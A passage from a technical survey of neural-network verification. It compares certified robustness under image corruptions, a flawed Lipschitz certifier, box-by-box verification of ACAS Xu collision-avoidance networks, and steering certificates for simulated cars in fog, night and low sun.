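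Le and Cao compare this spread with the improvements claimed in 11 papers on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt*. None of the papers gave confidence intervals, and the largest improvement was 9.85 points. The comparison is a fair reason to ask for repeated training runs, but it doesn't show that the improvements are noise, because Le and Cao trained their networks with an ordinary loss function and tested them at tiny radii. By contrast, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) uses radii of 0.1 and 0.3 for MNIST networks trained to be certifiable, and such networks may vary less.

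Le and Cao also warn against simply picking the seed with the highest share. They split the 100 images into halves and checked whether networks with a high share on one half also had a high share on the other. On MNIST, the correlation was at least 0.97, so a network with a high share would probably also have one on new images. On the Mars images, the correlation ranged from 0.31 to 0.83 depending on the radius. Chance may explain much of this weakness, because each half had only 50 images and the differences between seeds were small. In either case, an operator who retrains a network needs to measure its coverage again, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

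### Fog, blur and low contrast

The rates above are for clean test images. CIFAR-10-C contains copies of the CIFAR-10 test images altered by 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. *Certified Adversarial Defenses Meet Out-of-Distribution Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2021) tested smoothed classifiers on these copies, with each ball centred on the corrupted image, as it would be in a deployed system. It reports the average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. *Confidence-aware Training of Smoothed Classifiers for Certified Robustness* (2022) reports the same measure and the share of images that the vote classifies correctly without abstaining. The table gives both papers' results for the basic training method with σ = 0.25.

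| Images | Average radius (2021) | Average radius (2022) | Correct without abstaining (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.424 | 76.6% |
| Mean of 15 corruptions | 0.363 | 0.343 | 64.4% |
| Brightness | 0.439 | 0.378 | 71.0% |
| Fog | 0.187 | 0.197 | 52.4% |
| Contrast | 0.137 | 0.146 | 39.4% |

Fog reduces both the number of correct answers and the average radius around those that remain. Dividing the average radius by the share of correct images gives an average of 0.55 for correctly classified clean images and 0.38 for foggy ones. A system that requires a substantial radius would therefore probably lose more of its correct certified images in fog than the drop in accuracy suggests. Neither paper reports coverage, which would also include wrong answers that meet the radius requirement.

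Sun and colleagues attribute the problem to the noise used in training. This noise is mostly fine speckle, so the network learns to tolerate changes in fine detail, whereas fog and low contrast change the broad pattern of light and dark. To test this, they added regular wave patterns to clean images and found that coarse waves reduced the average radius much more than fine ones. Training networks on images with random changes at every scale raised the average radius over all corruptions from 0.363 to 0.460, but only to 0.275 for fog and 0.220 for low contrast. Corruption did more damage on ImageNet, where it cut the basic method's average radius from 0.600 to 0.256.

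Nobody appears to have repeated these measurements on the stronger networks of 2025 and 2026. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) tests newer smoothed classifiers on CIFAR-10-C but reports only their plain accuracy. One classifier drops from 92.7% on clean images to 88.3% on CIFAR-10-C. This is a much smaller loss than in the earlier experiments, but the classifier's certified radii may have shrunk more than its accuracy did.

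*What You See Is What You Certify* (2026) is the nearest recent experiment, though it tests a different kind of certificate. It identifies bird classes by codes built from their parts, and tests the certificates on images with noise, blur or reduced contrast. How much a class's code differed from all others barely predicted how often its certificates were wrong on these images, with correlations between −0.17 and 0.14 in the three set-ups.

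*Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certifies a whole population of altered images. It proves lower bounds on a classifier's accuracy when the colour, hue or brightness of its images shifts by a limited amount. These bounds could reassure an operator who expects such a shift, but they don't add to coverage because they don't guarantee anything about an individual image.

### Stable answers that are wrong

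The main limit of run-time certification is that a stable answer can still be wrong. Tobler and colleagues give both the share of test images that pass and the share that pass with the correct answer, which makes it possible to work out how often each group is wrong:

| Data set | Radius | Accuracy | Pass (coverage) | Pass and correct | Errors among passes | Errors among failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
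| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.74% | 95.40% | 0.4% | 30% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 83.65% | 79.54% | 5% | 42% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 46.12% | 35.95% | 22% | 60% |

Errors are much rarer among the images that pass certification. But more than one in five certified answers on CIFAR-10 is wrong, and the certificates for those wrong answers are as valid as the others.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Input Validation for Neural Networks via Runtime Local Robustness Verification*, proposed using the check to filter out errors, because correctly classified images usually have larger certified radii than misclassified ones. On an MNIST network with 98.62% accuracy, rejecting images with radii below 0.01 removed 75% of the misclassified images and 3% of the correctly classified ones. If these rates held for all traffic, the system would accept 96% of images and its error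 rate would fall from 1.4% to about 0.4%. The estimates are based on 100 images of each kind.

Liu and colleagues used general verifiers, and running time was an obstacle. A complete verifier took 11 seconds per query on a network with only 100 neurons. An incomplete verifier took less than a second on the same network, and its radii were at least 44% of the exact ones, except where it returned zero.

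An altered image can also pass, because the system builds the ball around the image it receives. If the image passes at radius r, the network gives the same label to every image within r of it. So if the network classifies the original correctly and the altered version wrongly, the original must be more than r away. A pass therefore rules out errors caused by a change smaller than r, but fog or a sticker on a road sign can move an image much further than that.

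*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) made small changes, of up to 0.5, to CIFAR-10 images to fool a smoothed classifier, then applied an approximate certificate that needs less computation, at the same radius. About 11% of the altered images still passed, and the classifier gave roughly a tenth of those the wrong label. By the argument above, it had probably misclassified most of these before the changes.

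### Certifiers with errors of their own

A pass is also worthless if the certifier is faulty. Tobler and colleagues found that the software for a widely used Lipschitz certification design, which Leino and colleagues published in 2021, could certify answers that were not robust. In one demonstration, they took an ordinary MNIST network and repeatedly halved the weights in one layer while doubling those in the next, which leaves the network's behaviour essentially unchanged. The certifier then reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. The researchers found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images, so true coverage at that radius was at most about 13%.

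The cause was a constant, 10⁻⁹, that the program added to the length of a vector to avoid dividing by zero. When the weights were very small, this constant made the Lipschitz bound too low. The researchers also found that if all the scores for an image were equal, the program certified the answer at any radius, even though such an image lies on the border between classes. They found, too, that rounding could turn the bounds for very small weights into zero, which made every answer look robust.

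Repairing the code would not have been enough, because the method it used, power iteration, approaches the operator norm from below. For example, a matrix that stretches one axis by 3 and leaves the other unchanged has an operator norm of 3. Starting from the vector (1, 1), power iteration estimates it as 2.24 and then 2.98. If the program stops there, the bound is too low and the certified radius is too large.

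Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It repeatedly multiplies the matrix by its own transpose, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and undoes the repeated multiplication with further square roots. For the same matrix, the estimates are 3.16, 3.009 and 3.0001, so stopping early reduces coverage but never produces a false certificate. They wrote the certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks a program against a formal statement of what it should do. The certifier calculates with exact fractions to avoid rounding errors.

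On the networks in the table above, the stricter certifier's coverage is only 0.02 to 0.30 points below that of the older software. Its larger limitation is that it currently handles only fully connected ReLU networks without the constant terms that most networks add. On CIFAR-10 at radius 0.141, its certified accuracy is 35.95%, compared with 81.7% for LipNeXt, whose certifier has no such machine-checked proof. The stricter certifier's proof also assumes that the network itself calculates exactly, although a deployed network rounds its numbers. Tobler and colleagues leave accounting for this rounding to future work.

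## Aircraft collision avoidance: boxes over the whole input space with a table as fallback

Engineers can divide the whole input space of a five-input network into regions and check each one before deployment, which isn't feasible for an image classifier because it has too many inputs. The most studied example comes from ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that advises once a second whether to turn away from an intruder. Its decisions come from lookup tables too large for current aircraft computers, so researchers have proposed replacing the tables with small neural networks. One such design uses the network only in boxes where it is proven to agree with the table, and uses stored pieces of the table everywhere else.

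### The tables and the networks that compress them

ACAS Xu describes an encounter by seven quantities: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading relative to the aircraft's own, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. It then issues one of five advisories. "Clear of conflict" requires no manoeuvre, and the other four are left or right turns, either weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second).

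The designers modelled encounters as a Markov decision process, in which each action leads to possible next states with known probabilities, and computed in advance the expected cost of every advisory at every point of a grid. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026) describes the resulting five tables, one for each previous advisory. The grid has 10 times to loss of vertical separation, 41 distances, 39 values for each of the two angles and 12 for each of the two speeds. This gives nearly 90 million states per table, and each table takes up 944 MB. In flight, the system looks up the current state and issues the advisory with the lowest cost.

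The five tables together need almost 5 GB. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recent flight management computer has 512 MB of memory. To save memory, Kyle Julian and colleagues trained 45 networks to imitate an early version of the tables, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine times to loss of vertical separation. Each network has 300 neurons and takes the other five quantities as inputs. The networks take up about 53 kB each, or 2.4 MB in total, but they only approximate the tables.

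### Checking each box against the table

Damour, de Grancey and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System*, propose a hybrid design that treats the table as the specification. They cut the input space into boxes whose corners are neighbouring grid points. For each box, they collect the advisories that the table gives at the corners and try to prove that the network gives no others:

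advisories the network can give in the box ⊆ advisories the table gives in the box

In an invented example, a box spans one grid step in distance, direction and heading, so it has eight corners. The table gives "clear of conflict" at six of them and "weak left" at the other two. The network computes a cost for each advisory, and the advisory with the lowest cost is selected. Suppose bound propagation shows that the cost of "clear of conflict" stays below 60 throughout the box, while the costs of "weak right" and both strong turns stay above 70. None of those three advisories can then be selected, so the box passes. If the lower bound for "weak right" were 45, the result would be "unknown", and a slower verifier would have to check the box.

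Damour and colleagues first ran DeepPoly, a fast but incomplete verifier, which took about 15 minutes per design. They then ran two complete verifiers, Reluplex and Planet, on the boxes DeepPoly left undecided, which took another 48 to 63 hours. The hard boxes were mostly in areas where ACAS Xu orders a turn, because the costs of different advisories are close together there.

The system stores every failed box with the matching part of the table. In flight, a check module compares the current input with the limits of the stored boxes. If the input lies in one of them, the system uses the table, and otherwise it uses the network. The hybrid therefore gives an acceptable advisory on every input in the checked domain, even if the network is poor. Christensen and colleagues point out for a similar design that a worse network requires more memory, because the system has to store more of the table,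 but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

The guarantee is less strict where the table changes from one advisory to another. In 87% of the boxes, the table gives a single advisory, so a network that passes the check there agrees with the table exactly. In the other 13%, the network can pass while giving any of the advisories found at the box's corners, and can switch between them at points where the table would not.

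### How many boxes fail

Damour and colleagues ran the check only for aircraft at the same altitude and at one pair of speeds, 438 feet per second for the aircraft and 414 for the intruder (about 480 and 450 km/h). This left three inputs and 304,000 boxes. Letting both speeds vary would give 36,784,000 five-dimensional boxes (304,000 × 11 × 11), because the 12 values of each speed have 11 gaps between them. The paper prints this total as "36,784.10⁶", with a decimal comma, which is easy to misread as 36.8 billion.

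The memory used to store the failed boxes indicates how many there were. A three-dimensional box has six limits of four bytes each, or 24 bytes. The original network's failed boxes used 974 kB, or about 40,600 boxes (13% of the total). Those of two retrained networks used only 4.1 and 4.0 kB, or about 170 boxes each (0.06%).

The second figure is uncertain. Christensen and colleagues quote 162 kB and 39 kB for the retrained networks in the same study, which would mean about 6,750 and 1,625 failed boxes (2.2% and 0.5%). They also report that the networks agree with the table at rates of 95.4% and 95.8%. A wrong advisory at a grid point usually makes at least one adjoining box fail, so these rates fit the larger counts better. But the rates may be averages over all speeds, and the networks could be more accurate at the one pair of speeds that Damour and colleagues checked.

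The fixed speeds matter more for coverage than either percentage. A three-dimensional box has no width in the two speed dimensions, and a real encounter almost never has speeds of exactly 438 and 414 feet per second. The proved boxes therefore contain practically no traffic in the full input space, even if 99.94% of all the boxes passed. Damour and colleagues justify fixing the speeds by arguing that these speeds are usually the worst case and that the table's decisions are similar when an aircraft flies more slowly. The proofs don't extend to the slower speeds, though this may be a sensible way to begin.

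Proofs for all speeds would take the complete verifiers eight to ten months on the same hardware, assuming 121 times as many boxes and the same time per box, although many computers could share the work. The failure rate may also be higher. Boniol and colleagues put the hybrid's memory at 65 MB or more per table, based on a 2023 thesis by Arthur Clavière that still fixed one of the table's parameters. The few kilobytes of failed boxes at one pair of speeds may therefore be a poor guide to other speeds.

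### Rounding the inputs, or doing without the network

Engineers can avoid most of this work by rounding. Christensen and colleagues tested this on two simplified systems related to ACAS Xu, HCAS for turns and VCAS for climbs and descents. Their system first rounds each incoming state to the nearest grid point. All inputs that round to the same point get the same answer, so running the network once at that point checks its answer for all of them. The researchers ran the networks at every grid point, about 2.2 million for HCAS and 36.5 million for VCAS, and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong.

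The networks matched the table at 99.65% of the HCAS points and 97.77% of the VCAS points. Christensen and colleagues call these figures "neural network coverage", but each grid point counts equally, regardless of how often aircraft come near it. The complete systems took up 4.8 MiB for HCAS and 223 MiB for VCAS.

Rounding can also change the advisory between grid points, where the original tables interpolate, so the guarantee of agreement holds only at the grid points. HCAS is also much simpler than ACAS Xu. It fixes both speeds at 200 feet per second, and each of its 40 networks handles 53,792 states. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a similarly fine grid over the full operating range would have about 1.2 billion states for each comparable part of ACAS Xu.

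Boniol and colleagues compress the tables without a network. They write each grid state as 30 bits and convert each table into a binary decision diagram, a chart of yes-or-no questions about those bits that stores identical branches only once. The diagrams use 1.8 to 2.8 MB per table and reproduce the table's advisory exactly at every grid point. However, they store only the final advisory, not the costs that ACAS Xu needs to combine for several intruders at once. For a single intruder, they are smaller and more exact than the hybrid, which removes much of the reason for using a network here.

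### A share of boxes is not a share of traffic

Boxes that cover the full range of speeds would still not give a coverage figure by themselves, because aircraft spend far more time in some of them than in others. Boniol and colleagues show how much this could matter. They took five of the original 45 networks, one for each previous advisory, and compared them with the tables separately for states that need no manoeuvre and states that need one:

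| Network | Match where the table says "clear of conflict" | Match where the table orders a turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.76% | 57.44% |
| 2 | 96.58% | 69.95% |
| 3 | 92.30% | 68.53% |
| 4 | 98.54% | 59.58% |
| 5 | 98.22% | 59.87% |

The overall match rate depends on the share of states that call for a turn. The first network would match the table 97.4% of the time if one state in a hundred called for a turn, 77.6% if half did, and 61.5% if nine in ten did.

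The mix of advisories varies widely with distance. Damour and colleagues found that the table's advisory is "clear of conflict" in 95% of states beyond 10,000 feet but in only 15% of states within 5,000 feet. The networks therefore probably do well for most flight time, but they do badly in the last seconds before a possible collision. An operator could correctly measure high coverage over all flight hours and low coverage over dangerous encounters. In a hybrid built on networks like these, the network would mostly issue "clear of conflict", while the stored table would handle many of the turn advisories.

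These match rates do not measure coverage, because comparing answers at grid points proves nothing about the space between them. They may also understate the networks' accuracy. Boniol and colleagues used tables with ten values for the time to loss of vertical separation, but Julian and colleagues built their networks for nine. The tables may have changed since the networks were trained, in which case some of the mismatches reflect that change rather than a failure of compression.

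### Traffic weights from encounter models

Aviation already uses encounter models, which could supply the missing weights. An encounter model is a statistical description of how aircraft move when they come near each other. Developers fit it to recorded radar tracks, then use it to generate random pairs of flight paths. The *European ACAS Xa CP1 validation report*, which evaluates the version of ACAS X for large crewed aircraft, used a model based on more than 12 million flight hours of European radar data to simulate close encounters equivalent to about 30 billion flight hours.

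To measure coverage, an engineer would run such encounters and record, for every simulated second, which box the state falls in. If pᵢ is the share of recorded seconds in box i, then:

c = sum of pᵢ over all boxes i that passed

The simulation would have to include the hybrid system itself, because each advisory changes the flight path and so determines which boxes the aircraft enters next. It would measure coverage only during close encounters, because the model generates only those. Coverage over all flight time would require adding the time between encounters.

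Counting by encounter would give a third figure. A one-minute encounter produces 60 inputs. If each input independently had a 0.06% chance of landing in a failed box, the table would take over at least once in about 3.5% of encounters. With a 13% chance, it would take over in nearly all encounters. But successive states are close together, so failures would tend to cluster in the same encounters, and the true shares would be lower.

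The weights would be less certain for unmanned aircraft because their traffic is new. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2025), a review of the field, cites an encounter model for air taxis learned from experts' preferences. A coverage figure based on that model would partly measure the experts' expectations.

No published study appears to have combined an encounter model with box-by-box verification of these networks. The closest is *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021), which derives such guarantees for networks based on VCAS. Its probabilities come from a model of random second-to-second aircraft motion and do not measure how often real aircraft enter each state. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) computes upper and lower bounds on the probability that an input to ACAS Xu violates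 a given property, but it assumes a distribution of inputs. Replacing that distribution with one from an encounter model would bring the method much closer to measuring coverage.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

Most proofs about the ACAS Xu networks concern a single advisory. The VNN-COMP benchmark that Ladner and colleagues describe has ten such properties. Verifiers check four on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each. One property requires the network to order a turn if the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Proving it doesn't establish that the turn comes early enough, that the next advisory won't reverse it, or that the aircraft will miss each other.

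*Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers* (Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues) distinguishes network verification, which checks outputs for given inputs in isolation, from system verification, which also follows how the aircraft move in response. Two studies connect these approaches. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2019) works out in which states each advisory is safe to give, then uses Reluplex to look for violations. It reports thousands in a network trained on a simplified policy. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) uses verifiers to bound the network's outputs, then computes every way an encounter could unfold if the aircraft's motion stays within set limits. Loosening those limits could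 lead to unsafe encounters.

The most complete test of the original 45 networks comes from Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They made assumptions that favour the system:

- The intruder flies straight at constant speed.
- The aircraft also keeps a constant speed and follows each advisory exactly and at once.
- The sensors have no errors.
- Every encounter starts more than 60,760 feet (about 18.5 km) apart, with "clear of conflict" as the first advisory.
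- A near collision means less than 500 feet of horizontal distance and no vertical separation, checked once a second.

The aircraft's speed could be anything from 100 to 1,200 feet per second, and the intruder's anything up to 1,200.

Bak and Tran work backwards from the near collisions. They divide all near collisions into 1,267,200 sets and compute, for each set, where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They keep only the earlier states in which the network would have given the advisory that leads to the near collision. To check this, they round the inputs so that they can run the network on each possible value. They then repeat the step. If no earlier states remain, the near collisions in that set cannot happen. If the earlier states include a permitted starting position, the rounded system is unsafe, and they replay the encounter without rounding to see whether the original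 networks fail too.

They usually found such failures in under a minute. In one, a slow aircraft starts to turn as soon as a fast intruder comes into range, but too late to avoid it. In another, the aircraft is already moving out of the path of an intruder approaching from behind, but the networks cause a near collision by turning the aircraft back.

They also looked for a range of speeds in which the system is safe, and proved that with rounded inputs it avoids every near collision for an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second (roughly 1,100 to 1,300 km/h), under the same assumptions. That is faster than an airliner, so the proof would cover very few unmanned aircraft. The proof also doesn't apply to the original networks without rounding. They found a near collision with those networks at 964 feet per second, just below this range.

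Random testing rarely finds these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters, with starting conditions drawn uniformly from the permitted ranges. Each batch contained about 17 near collisions for aircraft at the same altitude, or roughly one in 88,000 encounters. When the aircraft were changing altitude relative to each other, there were only about seven in all 150 million. These rates don't measure the risk per real encounter, because real traffic is not spread evenly over those ranges. In the near collisions at the same altitude, the aircraft averaged 133 feet per second and the intruder 998, which casts doubt on the speeds that Damour and colleagues chose as the usual worst case.

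The hybrid design would prevent these near collisions only if the table itself prevents them. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so their results don't show how many of the failures come from compression. Boniol and colleagues checked the ten standard properties on their exact diagrams and found that four fail on at least one of the five tables. Verifiers had proved some of these four for individual networks. Where a property fails on a table, a network that satisfies it would disagree with the table, and the hybrid would follow the table.

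A failed property doesn't necessarily mean a collision, and no table could rule out every collision, since a faster intruder can always chase an aircraft down. Developers therefore judge ACAS Xu by how much it reduces risk in simulated encounters. An earlier study of the original networks simulated 1.5 million encounters with realistic manoeuvres and sensor errors, and Bak and Tran cite its near-collision probability of about one in 10,000. Because the hybrid agrees with the table box by box, the table's simulated safety results also apply to the hybrid, except in the boxes where several advisories count as correct.

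## Camera steering in fog, at night and in low sun: regions defined by a disturbance

A camera image has too many colour values for the box-by-box approach. Engineers can still verify a camera network against a disturbance such as fog by describing the disturbance with one or a few numbers and proving a property for every value of those numbers. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) does this for small networks that steer a simulated car. Its bounds hold for every strength of fog along a whole route, and the car stayed in its lane in all five tests that received an informative certificate. But the verified regions are only lines through the space of images, and practically no frame from a real camera would lie on one.

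### Blends of a clear frame and a degraded frame

The researchers used a highway loop and an urban arterial road with tighter corners, both from the open-source driving simulator CARLA. For each road they trained one network in clear conditions only and another in a mix of clear conditions, fog, night and low sun. Each network turns the image from a front camera into a steering angle, while a separate controller holds the speed at 20 mph. The networks have between 5,152 and 101,888 ReLU neurons, because bound propagation takes a lot of computation for larger ones.

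At each chosen position on the route, the simulator renders a clear frame and a degraded frame from exactly the same camera position. The region consists of every blend of the two:

x(s) = clear + s × (degraded − clear), with s between 0 and 1

If a pixel has a brightness of 0.2 in the clear frame and 0.6 in fog, its brightness is 0.4 at s = 0.5, and every other pixel is also halfway between its two values. The verifier therefore has one unknown number, s, instead of thousands. The researchers divided the range of s into 16 pieces and used CROWN to bound the steering on each, because the bounds are tighter on narrower pieces. With only four pieces, the bound in one test was 1.07 times the limit.

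They rejected pixel balls because a ball around a clear frame would have to be very large to contain the same scene at night. It would then also contain images that no camera could form, so a bound over the whole ball would reveal little about driving at night.

They also tried a standard formula for fog, which fades the scene towards a uniform brightness with distance. It reproduced the simulator's fog fairly well, with an R² of 0.848 on the road area, but the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the simulator's. A collection of real photographs was unsuitable because the clear and foggy images of each scene came from separate drives, so they also differed in viewpoint. Rain was unsuitable because CARLA renders it with random changes over time, which a blend of two frames can't represent.

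### From the width of the lane to a steering limit

The lane is 3.5 m wide and the car 2.164 m, which leaves 0.668 m (2.19 ft) on each side when the car is centred. Ghalan and colleagues convert this distance into a limit on the steering error. For small angles, a constant error Δδ turns a car with speed v and wheelbase L at a rate of vΔδ/L. After t seconds, its heading is off by vΔδt/L, and it moves sideways at v times that angle. Adding up this movement over T seconds gives the sideways distance:

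y = v²T²Δδ / 2L

At a speed of 8.94 m/s, with a wheelbase of 3.005 m and T = 1.85 seconds, the car drifts its full 0.668 m if the steering error is 0.84 degrees. The network outputs steering as a fraction of the 70-degree maximum, so the tolerance is 0.0120 on that scale. For the same T, the tolerance is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, so at 60 mph, a more usual highway speed, it would be less than a tenth of a degree.

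The researchers chose T, the time a steering error persists, rather than deriving it from the formula. They set it to 1.85 seconds by looking at which steering errors made the car start to leave its lane on the highway, then used the same value for the arterial road.

Since the tolerance applies to a persistent error, the test compares it with the average steering difference over many positions. The arterial road has 133 positions, 1.6 seconds or about 14 m apart. At each one, the verifier bounds the difference between the network's steering on the blended frame and on the clear frame. The strength s can vary between positions. The test yields a certificate if no combination of strengths can push the average difference beyond the tolerance, to the left or right. An earlier version used the worst single frame instead of the average, but it rejected networks that drove well.

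Ten strengths at each of 133 positions would give 10¹³³ combinations, which the paper describes as impossible to drive or sample. But each position contributes to the average independently, so the largest possible average is the average of the 133 largest differences. The verifier therefore needs only 133 × 16 = 2,128 small bounds, which take a few minutes. Ordinary testing could use the same shortcut to estimate the worst combination from 1,330 images, although it might miss a worse strength between the ten it tried. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) offers an exact method that removes this uncertainty. Along a straight line between two inputs, a ReLU network's output is piecewise linear, so its extremes are at the ends of the pieces.

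### Twelve tests

Each test consists of three laps by one network in one condition, and the network fails if any part of the car leaves the lane. Four of the 16 tests took place in clear conditions, where the difference from the clear frame is zero by definition, so their certificates are uninformative. The table shows the other 12, with the car's greatest distance from the lane centre where it stayed in the lane:

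| Road and training | Fog | Night | Low sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, clear only | certified, 1.32 ft | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane |
| Highway, mixed | certified, 0.37 ft | certified, 0.85 ft | certified, 0.54 ft |
| Arterial, clear only | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane | not certified, left lane |
| Arterial, mixed | not certified, 1.95 ft | not certified, 1.00 ft | certified, 2.19 ft |

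The car stayed in its lane in all five certified tests. It left the lane in five of the other seven.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers verified the mixed-trained networks only after those networks had held their lane in all four conditions, so half of the 12 driving results were certain in advance. Trusting each network only in the conditions it was trained in would have predicted 11 of the 12 results, compared with 10 for the bounds. This rule would have been wrong only about the clear-trained network in highway fog, which the bounds correctly certified.

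T was chosen from the highway results, so the bounds' perfect record there partly reflects fitting. However, no highway verdict changes within a range of T whose upper end is 1.7 times its lower end. The arterial road is the fairer test, and there the bounds matched the driving in four of six cases. The bounds did not reflect how well the mixed-trained network drove. It received a certificate for low sun, where it used its entire 2.19 ft, but not for night, where it used less than half.

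### Failures at intermediate strengths

In full-strength fog on the arterial road, the clear-trained network's average steering difference was 0.69 times the tolerance, and in low sun it was 0.37 times. If the researchers had checked only these rendered conditions, they would have certified the network for both, yet the car left its lane on every lap. The differences were larger at intermediate strengths, at 1.01 times the tolerance in fog (s = 0.41) and 1.87 times in low sun (s = 0.60), so the researchers correctly rejected the network in both conditions when they considered every strength.

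Ghalan and colleagues say that these intermediate strengths explain why the car left its lane. But the car was driving in the full-strength conditions, where its average difference was within the tolerance. Something similar seems to have happened with the clear-trained network in low sun on the highway, where the car left its lane even though no strength exceeded the tolerance.

The averaging is a likely reason. Suppose a network steers wrongly by five times the tolerance at two neighbouring positions and perfectly at the other 131. Its average error is less than a tenth of the tolerance, but an error of five times the tolerance lasting 1.85 seconds would move the car about 11 ft sideways. Errors to the left at one bend can also cancel errors to the right at another. This kind of certificate bounds the average steering difference over a route but doesn't prove that the car stays in its lane.

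The researchers have not yet driven the car at the intermediate strengths, so the failures there are predictions. The predicted failure in fog is also marginal, because it would disappear if T were 1.83 seconds instead of 1.85.

A half-strength blend also differs from fog of half the density. Suppose dense fog leaves 50% of an object's contrast at 10 m and 6% at 40 m. Fog of half that density would leave 71% and 25%, while an equal blend of the clear and foggy frames leaves 75% and 53%. The blend therefore shows distant parts of the road far more clearly than thin fog would. Rendering thinner fog in the simulator and driving through it would show whether the predicted failure is real.

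### Two refusals with real counterexamples

The mixed-trained network drove well in fog and at night on the arterial road but received no certificate for either. A tighter verifier could not have certified either test, because Ghalan and colleagues give actual combinations of strengths that break the limit. When they set the strength separately at each position, the network's average difference reached 1.179 times the tolerance in fog, and 1.210 times in the opposite direction at night.

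The car stayed in its lane because each lap applied one disturbance strength to the whole road, and no single strength pushes the average past the limit. In the counterexamples, the strength changes about every 14 m, each time to the value that pushes the steering furthest to the same side. Real fog is patchy, but its patches aren't arranged to push the steering to one side. A region in which the strength can change only gradually along the road would be more realistic and might allow a certificate.

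These verdicts also depend on T. The paper points out that its range for the highway includes 1.5 seconds, a typical reaction time for surprised drivers. At 1.5 seconds, the tolerance would be 52% larger and both counterexamples would be within it. But the clear-trained network's worst single strength in arterial fog would also be within it, even though that network left the lane.

### Two roads in one simulator

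Fog was much harder to certify on the arterial road than on the highway. The researchers ruled out network size as the reason because smaller networks had wider bounds in fog. Using the highway's image resolution did not help either. They also trained 16 more mixed-condition networks for the arterial road, in two sizes with eight random seeds each. None passed a driving test stricter than the one in the main study, and every network that got as far as fog failed there. The published network's narrow passes may therefore not be typical.

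Ghalan and colleagues attribute the difference, by elimination, to the road itself. The arterial road is straighter overall but has tighter bends, with a minimum radius of 22 to 27 m compared with 45 to 63 m on the highway. This is plausible, but two roads aren't enough to separate the effect of bends from that of scenery or lighting. For example, the low sun leaves the whole arterial road in the shadow of the terrain. Whatever the cause, a certificate for one road is no evidence about another, so an operator would need new frames and new bounds for each route.

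The method also relies on a simulator to produce the frames, because a real car can't photograph the same scene from exactly the same place in clear weather and in fog. Every certificate therefore depends on the simulator's fog resembling real fog. Fog from the failed formula looked similar to the simulator's but made the network steer differently, and real fog could do the same.

### When a real foggy frame would count as covered

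The paper does not measure coverage, which would be practically zero by the strict definition. Each region is a line segment with no volume in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a little sensor noise, a passing car or a few centimetres' difference in position is enough to take a real frame off it. No region covers the positions between the chosen ones.

To cover real frames, the researchers would have to extend the certificate to all images within some distance e of a segment, which turns the line into a tube. An operator could then take a foggy frame x from a known position and find the closest blend:

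s = (x − clear) · (degraded − clear) / ‖degraded − clear‖²

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products. Any result below 0 becomes 0, and any result above 1 becomes 1. The frame is covered if its distance from this blend is at most e.

In an invented example, an image has two pixels, one of road surface and one of lane marking. Their brightness values are 0.2 and 0.8 in the clear frame, and both are 0.6 in full fog. A camera records 0.42 and 0.74. The formula gives s = 0.5, for which the blended values are 0.4 and 0.7. The recorded frame is about 0.045 away from this blend, so it is covered only if the certificate holds for a tube that extends at least that far from the blend.

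The tube must also cover changes in the camera's position, unless the researchers verify position as another variable. A small sideways shift moves every edge in the picture, so it could easily put a frame further from the segment than a moderate change in the fog would. But widening the tube brings back the problem with pixel balls, because the verifier has to consider more images that no camera would produce.

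The operator would also have to measure coverage over whole drives instead of single frames, because the certificate applies to an average over 133 positions. A drive would be covered if its frame at every position lay in the tube for that position. The operator would then need to know what share of actual drives meet this condition, which depends on how often each kind of weather occurs.

A region that covers more disturbances would need more directions. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that represents a region as a central input plus any number of directions, with limits on how far the input can move along each. A region for fog combined with glare could have one direction for each. It would still be a flat sheet without volume, so real frames would fall outside it for the same reasons.

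An operator could instead compare the network's behaviour on real and simulated frames. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) judges an artificial camera by whether a controller acts the same on its images as on the original ones. In a simulation of a car climbing a hill, one artificial camera had a slightly lower pixel error than another (0.0023 compared with 0.0029) but a much larger action error (0.248 compared with 0.018). Comparing actions on real foggy frames would be more informative about steering than pixel distance, but it would be statistical evidence and would not show that the frames are in V.

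### Regions from a learned model of the disturbance

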